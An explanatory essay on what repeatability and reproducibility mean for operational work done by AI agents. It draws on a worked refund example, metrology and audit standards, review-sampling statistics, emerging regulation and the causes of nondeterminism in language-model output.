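# Repeatability and Reproducibility of Operational Work Done by AI

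## What it means for work to be repeatable

Repeatability is how close the results are when the same task is run again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how close they are when a condition has changed, such as the date, the operator or the equipment. Both terms come from the science of measurement, and people now apply them to operational work done by artificial intelligence, including handling refunds, sorting security alerts, reconciling accounts and changing software. Operational work recurs, follows an organisation's rules and changes something real, such as a payment, a record or a running system. Anyone who has to approve or audit this work has reason to ask whether it would come out the same a second time. The answer depends on what counts as "the same", which is less obvious for an AI system than for a thermometer.

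### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that an €80 coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for a refund. The shop's policy grants a full refund for damaged goods but keeps a 10% fee when a customer has only changed their mind. The shop handles such requests with an agent, which is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task is done.

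A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values it needs, called arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call, returns the result and keeps a record. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model receives standing instructions and the user's task and responds with tool calls. The tools run, and the model then either makes more calls or writes a final response. The harness also sets limits, such as the maximum of ten rounds in Yagubyan's experiments.

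For the grinder, the agent reads the message, calls one tool to look up the order and another to fetch the refund policy, and concludes that a cracked lid counts as damage. It then calls the payment tool with the order number and the amount, 80. Its final text is a short note, which the harness emails to the customer. A run is one such execution, from instruction to final result. A run's trajectory, which some researchers call a trace, is its sequence of actions.

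### Same conditions and changed conditions

Suppose the shop now gives the same request to the same agent again. Metrologists, who study measurement, have a settled way of describing such a repetition in their common dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. The VIM defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. *Measurement repeatability* and *measurement reproducibility* are both measurement precision, under different sets of conditions.

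JCGM's entry for *repeatability condition of measurement* lists what has to stay the same, and there is a matching entry for reproducibility. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the standard ISO 5725, gives nearly the same lists. Neither body wrote its definitions for agents, so the last column below is a rough translation for the refund agent.

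| Condition | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | same or similar | same or similar | the customer's message and the order record |
| Procedure | same | same in ISO 5725; may differ in the VIM | the instructions and the refund policy |
| Operator | same | different | the person or system that starts the run |
| Equipment | same | different | model version, harness and tools |
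| Operating conditions | same | not specified | the model's settings |
| Location | same | different | the machine or provider that runs the model |
| Time | short interval | not specified | minutes, or months |

ISO treats repeatability and reproducibility as two extremes, with intermediate conditions where only one or a few factors vary. Running the refund agent a month later with everything else unchanged would be an intermediate case. For agents, it is simpler to let "reproducibility" cover any deliberate change of conditions. Whoever claims it should then state what changed and what did not, as JCGM recommends with its own definition. The claim means little unless the reader knows whether the model version changed.

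Holding the conditions fixed takes more care than the table suggests. Once the first run has paid the refund, the order record reads "refunded", so a second run on the live system starts from a different case, in which a good agent should decline to pay. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, therefore advises testers to reset any state that the tools can modify between attempts, and to report whether the tools produced new responses or returned frozen ones. Settings can also differ from those logged. In Khatchadourian's own experiments, the logs showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words), but the requests had omitted that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default.

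Determinism is the strictest form of repeatability, in which identical input always gives identical output. A line of ordinary code that subtracts a 10% fee from €80 is deterministic. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, warn that this expectation does not carry over directly to language models, even at settings intended to make them deterministic. Repeated tests cannot establish determinism because, as Khatchadourian points out, agreement across a finite number of runs is an observation under stated conditions and proves nothing about all future runs.

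Computing papers from before May 2020 may use "reproduced" for what the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) now calls "replicated", and vice versa. The ACM, a learned society that publishes much of the field's research, awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained again. Under its earlier rules, which *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) preserves as version 1.0, a result was "replicated" if the other team used some of the original authors' materials and "reproduced" if it used none. The ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match usage in other sciences. A result is now "reproduced" if a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and "replicated" if a different team obtains it with a different setup.

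ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" but left "repeatability" unchanged. Its current *Artifact Review and Badging* still defines repeatability as researchers being able to reliably repeat their own computation. ACM's "reproduced" is narrower than reproducibility in metrology, which allows the equipment to change as well as the people.

### Five levels of sameness

ISO 5725 confines itself to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A refund run yields an amount, but also a decision, a series of tool calls and an email. Two such bundles are neither close nor far apart until someone has chosen what to compare. There are at least five reasonable choices:

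1. Identical text. Everything the model wrote, tool calls and email included, matches character for character.
2. The same actions in the same order. Both runs called the same tools in the same sequence, whatever values they passed.
3. The same arguments. The calls also carried the same values, such as the order number and the amount.
4. The same outcome. Both runs reached the same decision and left the same state behind: the order marked as refunded, €80 in the customer's account.
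5. Agreement on the properties that later steps use. The shop's bookkeeping reads the amount, and its warehouse needs to know whether the grinder is coming back. Results that match on all such properties are what Mandl and colleagues call process-equivalent, however else they differ.

The evidence for the outcome is in the systems the agent acted on, and the agent's closing message is a poor substitute. *Work Agents* (2026) gives the example of AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks on a phone. The evaluator for a messaging task checks the recipient's number and the message in the phone's database.

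Four pairs of refund runs show that two runs can match at one level and differ at another. The runs in each pair are alike except for the difference named. In the last and most extreme pair, the runs match exactly, but both wrongly deduct the 10% fee.

| Pair of runs | Identical text | Same actions, same order | Same arguments | Same outcome | Agreement for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
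| Only the email wording differs | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The two lookups come in another order | no | no | yes, matching calls by tool | yes | yes |
| One run pays €80, the other €72 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Both runs pay €72, which is wrong | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The wording of emails usually differs. Yagubyan found that final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the sequence of tools was identical. For the refund, this is harmless as long as both emails make the same promises. If one email told the customer to keep the grinder and the other told them to send it back, the payments would still match, but the warehouse would not know what to expect. The pair would then fail at the last level.

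The "yes" under arguments for this pair also depends on the harness sending the agent's final text as the email. If the agent had sent the email through a tool, the message body would be an argument, and the same difference would count as a difference in arguments. A comparison therefore needs a written rule about which fields it covers. Khatchadourian adds that the rule should remove formatting differences deliberately and should not discard fields just to raise the score.

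The agent can fetch the policy and the order in either sequence, because neither lookup depends on the other. Whether the arguments agree across the two runs, however, depends on how the calls are paired. Yagubyan compares runs step by step and counts two different tools at the same step as no agreement. If the calls are paired by tool instead, the two runs passed exactly the same values. Sequence does matter once a payment is involved, because an agent that pays before fetching the policy has not applied the policy, even though it called all the same tools.

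If one run pays €80 and the other pays €72, a reviewer who compares only the names of the tools will miss the difference. Yagubyan also found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, but those arguments mostly varied in how a search was phrased or a date was written. Such differences can be harmless, while a difference in the amount paid is not.

Some levels imply others. Identical text implies identical actions and arguments, because the tool calls are part of the text, but it does not guarantee the same outcome, since the payment service may accept a call one day and reject it the next. Matching arguments at every step imply matching actions, but matching actions do not imply matching arguments, as the €80 and €72 runs show. Matching decisions and matching trajectories do not imply each other. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), which deals with software that stores an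 agent's run as a log of events, warns that two runs can leave the same state in the system's records but have different effects outside it. The shop's database may read "€80 refunded" after both runs even though, in one of them, a retry paid the customer twice.

The gap between decision and trajectory also appears in tests. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle a made-up trade record with a negative price three times. All three runs recorded the decision "quarantine", so the work would look repeatable to someone who checked only the decision. However, the first run also called a tool to escalate the case to a human, while the other two did not. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift in which actions an agent takes from drift in their order. The missing escalation is drift in which actions were taken, the more serious kind.

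### Correct, robust and reviewable

The two runs that both pay €72 agree at every level, and both underpay the customer by €8. In ISO's terms, precision depends only on the spread of random errors and has no relation to the true value. The closeness of the average result to the true value is a separate quantity, called trueness. A steady €8 shortfall is a bias, and running the agent another hundred times would neither remove nor reveal it. It shows up only when the payments are compared with the policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also separates consistency from correctness, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt counts as fully consistent on it.

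Repeatability can come from doing less. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a text-only baseline, the model Granite 3.3, had the same recorded verdict in all eight trials of each of 50 compliance alerts without looking up any facts. Correct work also need not be repeatable. If the policy lets the shop choose between a refund and a replacement, two runs may have different outcomes and both be right.

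Robustness means that an agent should treat requests with the same meaning alike, even when they are worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". A repeatability test would never catch a failure of this kind, because it repeats the request word for word. A deterministic agent could pass the test and still refund every customer who writes "cracked" while charging the fee to every customer who writes "not in one piece". In metrology's terms, this is a question of reproducibility, with the wording as the changed condition. Raj and colleagues extend robustness to the task environment, for instance by reordering the columns of a database or changing its date format. They report that agents that coped with rephrased instructions were still brittle when the environment changed.

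Work is reviewable if someone who was not present can establish what the agent did, on what basis, and whether it met the rules. Repeatability and reviewability do not require each other, but repeatability makes review easier in one respect. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing, presumably because an auditor who knows the path of one run cannot assume the next run will follow it.

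Suppose the provider has withdrawn the model that handled the grinder refund, so nobody can run it again. If the harness stored the customer's message, the order as it stood that day, the version of the policy, and every call with its result, an auditor can still confirm that the customer reported damage, that the policy granted a full refund, and that the shop paid €80. The run is still reviewable, though no longer repeatable. Mandl and colleagues take this position for regulated software development, where traceability requires the information that explains how a new state arose and why the process accepted it, but not an exact repeat of the model's work. An auditor cannot tell from such a record whether another run would have paid the same amount, which matters much less for judging this refund than for judging the agent.

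Suppose instead that the agent pays €80 every time and the harness saves only the words "refund approved". The work is repeatable, but a reviewer has nothing to check. Khatchadourian's data come close to this. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its recorded decision and its sequence of tools in all eight trials of all 50 compliance cases. But the study's logs do not consistently include the arguments and results of the tool calls. They also do not show whether a decision came from the model or from the software, which filled in a default label whenever it could not read one. A reader can therefore confirm that the recorded behaviour repeated, but cannot reliably establish which facts it was based on.

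## Why reviewers and regulators ask for repeatable work

A supervisor who runs a small refund desk can look at every refund before the money leaves. Once an agent settles thousands of refunds a week she no longer can, and most of the demand for repeatable work starts from that change. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents produce more work than people can check item by item.
2. Reviewers must therefore judge most of the work indirectly, by checking a sample, by redoing a few cases themselves, or by relying on how earlier runs turned out.
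3. An indirect judgement is sound only if the runs that nobody checked resemble the runs that somebody did.
4. So reviewers can trust an agent's work only if it is repeatable.

The steps of this argument do not fully support its conclusion. The error rate can stay similar from one month to the next even if no two runs match, and that may be all a reviewer needs when checking a sample of runs.

### More work than people can check

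The best evidence on volume comes from software development. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

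Developers started using the AI tools in different months, which let the researchers separate the effect of the tools from other changes at the company. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing each developer's monthly output before and after starting with AI, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The raw average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, but that increase also reflects other changes at the company. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

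The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

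If the percentages and the volumes share a starting point, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests at the end as at the beginning, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

These review figures describe one company over time, and the difference-in-differences comparison does not cover them. The company could have hired more reviewers or slowed down. Late in the period it began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval, so "more than people can check" partly reflects how much checking the company chose to assign to people. Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss incidents, undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain.

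Public code offers weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, but it had been only about 50% for them in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Neither study shows that volume caused the low review rates.

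Evidence from outside software is more anecdotal. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article on medicine manufacturing, cites an April 2026 warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration. The letter concerned AI-generated specifications and production records that had gone into use without adequate review by the quality unit.

An automated reviewer can look at every item, but nobody reads all of its verdicts either. The software company's managers have to trust the reviewer based on its past performance, so they have the same question about the tool that they had about the original work.

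### Redoing the work and reading the file

Requests for repeatable AI work have a parallel in financial auditing, where auditors usually have more transactions than they can inspect. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, lists re-performance as one of several ways to obtain evidence. In re-performance, the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally performed.

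To check the coffee grinder refund, an auditor would use the customer's message, the order and the refund policy to work out what the shop owed, then compare the answer with the €80 it paid. The auditor would not need to rerun the agent, just as nobody would ask a clerk to redo the refund from scratch. This kind of check, called re-performance, requires the original facts and a policy clear enough that two competent people would reach the same answer. In measurement terms, it tests the reproducibility of the outcome with a different operator. Where the policy leaves the shop a choice, a mismatch does not show that the agent made an error.

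The auditor's own calculation would reveal a steady €8 shortfall. Rerunning the agent is a separate test, and a weaker one for this purpose, because the same shortfall would recur.

The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, requires the auditor's working papers to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. They must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. This test does not require the work to be repeatable, so an auditor who watched a stock count in a warehouse that has since burned down can still document it properly.

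The documentation standard's test is close to what reviewability means for an agent, although the standard does not apply to a shop's refund records. A file can pass that test and still be useless for re-performance. If it records that the agent saw a photograph of a cracked lid, classed the lid as damaged and paid €80, but the photograph is gone, a stranger can follow what happened but cannot judge the photograph. If the file instead has the message, photograph and policy but no record of the agent's actions, the auditor can work out the right refund but cannot tell how the agent reached its own.

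Auditors come close to asking for determinism in one case, when they test fully automated controls. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on auditing a company's internal controls, an auditor who has tested such a control once may rely on it in later years without repeating the test. The auditor must first verify that the control has not changed, and the company must have effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations. The standard calls this benchmarking and allows it because automated controls generally do not break down through human failure. An auditor can therefore test the code that subtracts a 10% fee once and rely on that test for millions of later subtractions.

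Many reviewers who ask for repeatable AI work presumably hope to benchmark it, which means testing it once and relying on the result for as long as the system stays the same. This reasoning does not fit an agent whose decisions vary from run to run, even if its provider never changes the model. An auditor would have to sample the agent's decisions, much as they would sample the work of a department of clerks.

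### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a reviewer picks 300 of last month's refunds at random, checks each one properly and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 clean refunds is (1 − *p*)^300. At a fault rate of 1% that chance is about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The reviewer can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1%.

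The rule of three puts the upper limit on the fault rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean checks. The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean checks give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

At a shop that pays 20,000 refunds a month, a fault rate just under 1% would still mean almost 200 wrong refunds. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault they look at. If they miss half of them, the limit supported by 300 apparently clean runs rises to about 2%. Approvals without comment, such as those at the company that He and colleagues studied, are hard to use as evidence because nobody can tell how carefully the reviewer checked.

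Random samples also reveal little about rare kinds of case. If one refund in a hundred involves a gift bought by somebody else, a random sample of 300 will contain about three gift refunds. Finding no faults in those three is compatible with a fault rate as high as 63% for gift refunds. A reviewer who cares about them has to sample them separately.

So far the calculation covers only last month's refunds. Applying it to next month's requires a stable process, one whose fault rate stays about the same. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart, the engineer who founded statistical quality control, defined a process as under control when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary in future. If the shop's provider replaced the model after 200 of the 300 sampled runs, only the last 100 give the reviewer much evidence about the new model,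 and the limit rises to 3%.

An agent can be stable even if its output varies. Suppose an agent words every email differently, looks things up in varying order, and makes a mistake at random in one run out of 200, month after month. It would fail any strict test of repeatability, but a sample of its work from March would still be a good guide to how often it will make mistakes in April.

The deterministic agent described earlier charges the fee to customers who write "not in one piece". In March, one request in 200 contains that phrase. In April the shop starts selling in a country where customers use it far more often, and the fault rate jumps. The agent still produces identical output for identical requests, but a reviewer who relied on the March sample would now underestimate the fault rate. Identical output is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sampling to work.

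Determinism is useful in practice because one rerun shows how the agent will handle a particular request for as long as nothing changes, whereas an agent that varies may pass today and fail tomorrow on the same request. But running one request 300 times through a deterministic agent yields only one observation, so the rule of three does not apply. The reviewer needs 300 different requests, drawn from the work the agent will face.

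Repeatability also helps a shop treat customers equally, a goal largely separate from predicting fault rates. Two customers whose grinders have the same crack may object if one gets a refund and the other a replacement, even though the policy permits both. A reviewer who counts only policy breaches will miss this difference, so a shop that values equal treatment has to compare similar cases directly or write a policy that allows less discretion.

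### Consistent errors and inconsistent people

One objection to repeatability is that a repeatable agent can make the same error in every case of the same kind. Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 20,000 monthly refunds are for damaged goods worth €80 each. An agent that always deducts the fee from these refunds wrongly takes €16,000 from customers in a month, compared with €160 for an agent that makes the mistake at random in 1% of them.

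The usual reply is that consistent errors are easier to find and fix, which is true in this example. The consistent mistake affects one refund in ten, so a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of containing it. The random mistake affects one refund in 1,000, so a reviewer would need to check about 3,000 for a similar chance of finding one. Once the shop understands the consistent mistake, it can correct the instruction once, list every damaged-goods refund and pay each customer another €8. With random mistakes, it has to recheck all 2,000 to find the 20 customers it underpaid.

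All this assumes that reviewers recognise a mistake when they see it, but they may not. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example from a European medicine manufacturer in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The company used an AI tool to propose a risk class for deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures. Quality staff approved every proposal, and each looked reasonable by itself. A periodic review then compared several months of results by site and showed that one site's deviations had always been classed as low or medium risk.

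The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and gave deviations a low or medium score when those words were missing, even though some should have been rated high risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that a consistent error can be easier to miss when people review one case at a time, but that its consistency makes it visible when someone reviews a few hundred cases together.

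Another objection is that people are not repeatable either. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a study in which underwriters at an insurance company independently set premiums for the same cases. For a typical pair of underwriters, the two premiums differed by 55% of their average, for example $9,500 and $16,700. Executives had expected about 10%.

Experts disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other, as the underwriters did. In *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007), seven experienced software professionals estimated how long 60 tasks would take. Over three months, they estimated six of the tasks twice, and each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. The sample was small, and refund clerks probably vary less, because applying a refund policy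 is easier than estimating effort.

Drapeau concludes that determinism is the wrong thing to ask for, and that a manufacturer instead needs to show that it has characterised the variation, set limits on it and monitored it. Medicine manufacturers already validate biological tests whose results vary and depend on people whose performance varies from day to day. They manage this by writing procedures, qualifying staff for particular tasks, monitoring performance and making a named person accountable.

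The objection is a good argument against demanding identical output, but a weaker excuse for an agent whose variation nobody has measured. The insurance executives were wrong about their own underwriters because they had never checked, which is a reason to measure people as well as agents. Changes also spread differently among people and agents. If one of a shop's forty clerks picks up a bad habit, the others carry on as before, but if one model handles every refund, an update from its provider may change every refund on the same day.

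Drapeau similarly concedes that variable output alone would be manageable, but says it comes with training data that the user may not be able to inspect, confidence signals that do not track correctness, and changes that the provider controls. Those changes threaten stability directly, because a manufacturer cannot reassess a system after a change it does not know about. He proposes qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing when the person, version or task changes.

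He also admits that the human reviewer is a weak point. Reviewers see a finished document that may contain confidently stated errors, and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, makes them less likely to object. He would therefore test whether reviewers can spot specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The test would also provide a measured detection rate to replace the one assumed in the calculation from 300 clean runs.

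### Three regulatory answers

Regulators have responded to the same problem in quite different ways. The European rules drafted for making medicines are the most demanding. The European Union's AI Act relies on records, and the US banking agencies have so far excluded AI agents from their main guidance on models.

| | Draft Annex 22 | AI Act, Article 12 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | medicine manufacturing | high-risk AI systems in the EU | mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets |
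| Main requirement | fixed models with identical output for identical input | automatic logging of events | validation and monitoring in proportion to risk |
| Agents built on language models | barred from critical uses | permitted, with logs if the use is high-risk | out of scope |
| Legal force | none yet | binding law | non-binding guidance |

#### Medicine manufacturing

*Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicine inspectorates, consulted on it jointly in 2025. The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, which do not learn during use, and requires their output to be deterministic.

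The draft presents a ban on language models as a consequence of these conditions, stating that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". As a later section explains, engineers can make language models deterministic, with trade-offs, but this would not lift the ban because the draft names language models explicitly. They may still do non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

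Even this draft requires more than determinism. Manufacturers must also test the model on data that represent its intended use, with enough cases in every subgroup to support the statistics. Once the model is running, they must control changes to it, monitor its performance, and check whether the inputs still resemble those it was tested on. These rules address sampling problems that determinism does not solve, such as rare cases and a changing mix of requests.

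The PIC/S draft also includes a "no decrease" rule, which bars manufacturers from accepting a model that does a job worse than the person or system that did it before. Applying the rule requires knowing how well people were doing the job. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this, which puts them in the same position as the insurance executives.

Manufacturers may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but then they must train and monitor that person as they would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, this may mean reviewing every output, which is reasonable for a few dozen deviations a month but would not work for a system that already produces more than its reviewers can check.

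The ban may not survive into the final text. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 because the consultation had suggested support for allowing generative AI. In its *Good manufacturing practice* announcement for the workshop, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, how guardrails could remain effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some critical decisions are too sensitive for any combination of guardrails and human oversight to be enough. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Bioprocess Online (2026) that the feedback favoured judging each use by its risk over classifying systems by their technology.

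As of 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors' work plan calls for them to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027 as the publication date.

#### The AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, once the Act's rules for such systems apply. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. Article 12 does not require a second run to give the same result. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent whose wording varies could still meet that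 requirement if its accuracy holds steady.

The high-risk category includes uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. An agent that refunds coffee grinders would probably fall outside it, so the shop would have to decide for itself what to log. A log only makes review possible. Even with perfect records, the shop will keep paying €72 if nobody reads them.

#### US banks

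US banks have long checked their models, mostly statistical ones such as credit scores. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The guidance describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and continued monitoring as products, clients and markets change. Both check accuracy and stability, and neither requires identical output.

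A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need, so the guidance offers little direct help to a bank that wants to use an agent for refunds. It also excludes simple deterministic software that involves no statistical, economic or financial theory.

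The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies will issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. A Reuters report of 12 June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has published its own request, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

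Examiners from the three agencies have started asking what limits banks place on agents, how banks can shut them down, and whether banks can clearly track and audit an agent's decisions, according to an October Reuters report published in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", which includes generative and agentic AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations and that its language is mostly permissive. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the considerations it raises include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions and procedures for reversing harmful ones.

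Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors that examiners may weigh, including the consequences of an action, whether the bank can reverse it, how much the system may do without a person, and whether anyone can explain or trace its output. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions may carry more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The European drafters also begin with consequences, since their ban covers only critical uses, but they then require identical output, which is not among the factors the law firm lists.

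## Why the same request can produce different text

A language model that receives the same request twice will often produce two different texts, so it would fail the draft Annex 22's test of identical output for identical input. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software around the model normally picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors in the arithmetic, which can change the text even when random selection is turned off. Engineers who control the server that runs the model can remove both kinds of variation, but this slows the model down.

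### Choosing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 100-token email takes about 100 of these rounds.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula, in which *y*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature:

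*p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the refund agent has written "I'm sorry your grinder arrived" and the only plausible next tokens are "damaged", with a logit of 3, and "broken", with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, "damaged" has a probability of 73% and "broken" 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and at 0.1 the chance of "broken" falls to about 1 in 22,000.

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips random sampling and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. Even an exact tie need not introduce chance. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses software that breaks ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. In theory, then, the same request at temperature zero should always produce the same text.

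Reusing a seed is another way to make text repeatable, even at higher temperatures. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "damaged" if it is below 0.73. If the first run draws 0.80 and picks "broken", a second run with the same seed will draw 0.80 and pick "broken" too.

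For a fixed seed to work on a shared server, each request needs its own sequence of random numbers. A request's position among the others can change as they finish, so *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the sequence to the request rather than its position. Even with the same seed, the text can differ if the probabilities shift. If the random number is 0.7310 and the boundary between two words moves from 0.7311 to 0.7309, the agent writes a different word. Greedy decoding can also produce different text, because a small shift can change which logit is highest.

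### Tests at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and asked each model every question ten times. None of the models gave repeatable accuracy on all eight sets. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points.

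The chosen answers were much more stable than the text around them. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but its full text matched in all ten for only 36.8%. On college mathematics it chose the same answer every time for half of the questions, and its text never matched in all ten runs. (These figures come from tests in which the prompt included a few worked examples.)

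The study also reports a gap of about 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. Any two actual runs differed by far less, because the upper figure counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the lower figure counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the study's evidence about the cause is still relevant. Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama-3-8B on their own graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel chips that run most language models, without any of the usual techniques for speeding it up, and its output was deterministic. They could not inspect the commercial servers, but this result suggested that the variation came from how providers serve models to many customers at once.

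### Addition that depends on order

On paper, the order in which someone adds up a list of numbers does not matter. On a computer it can, because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example with 0.1 and 10²⁰ (written 1e20 in code):

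- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are about 16,000 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore rounds back to 10²⁰, and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The post also describes adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals.

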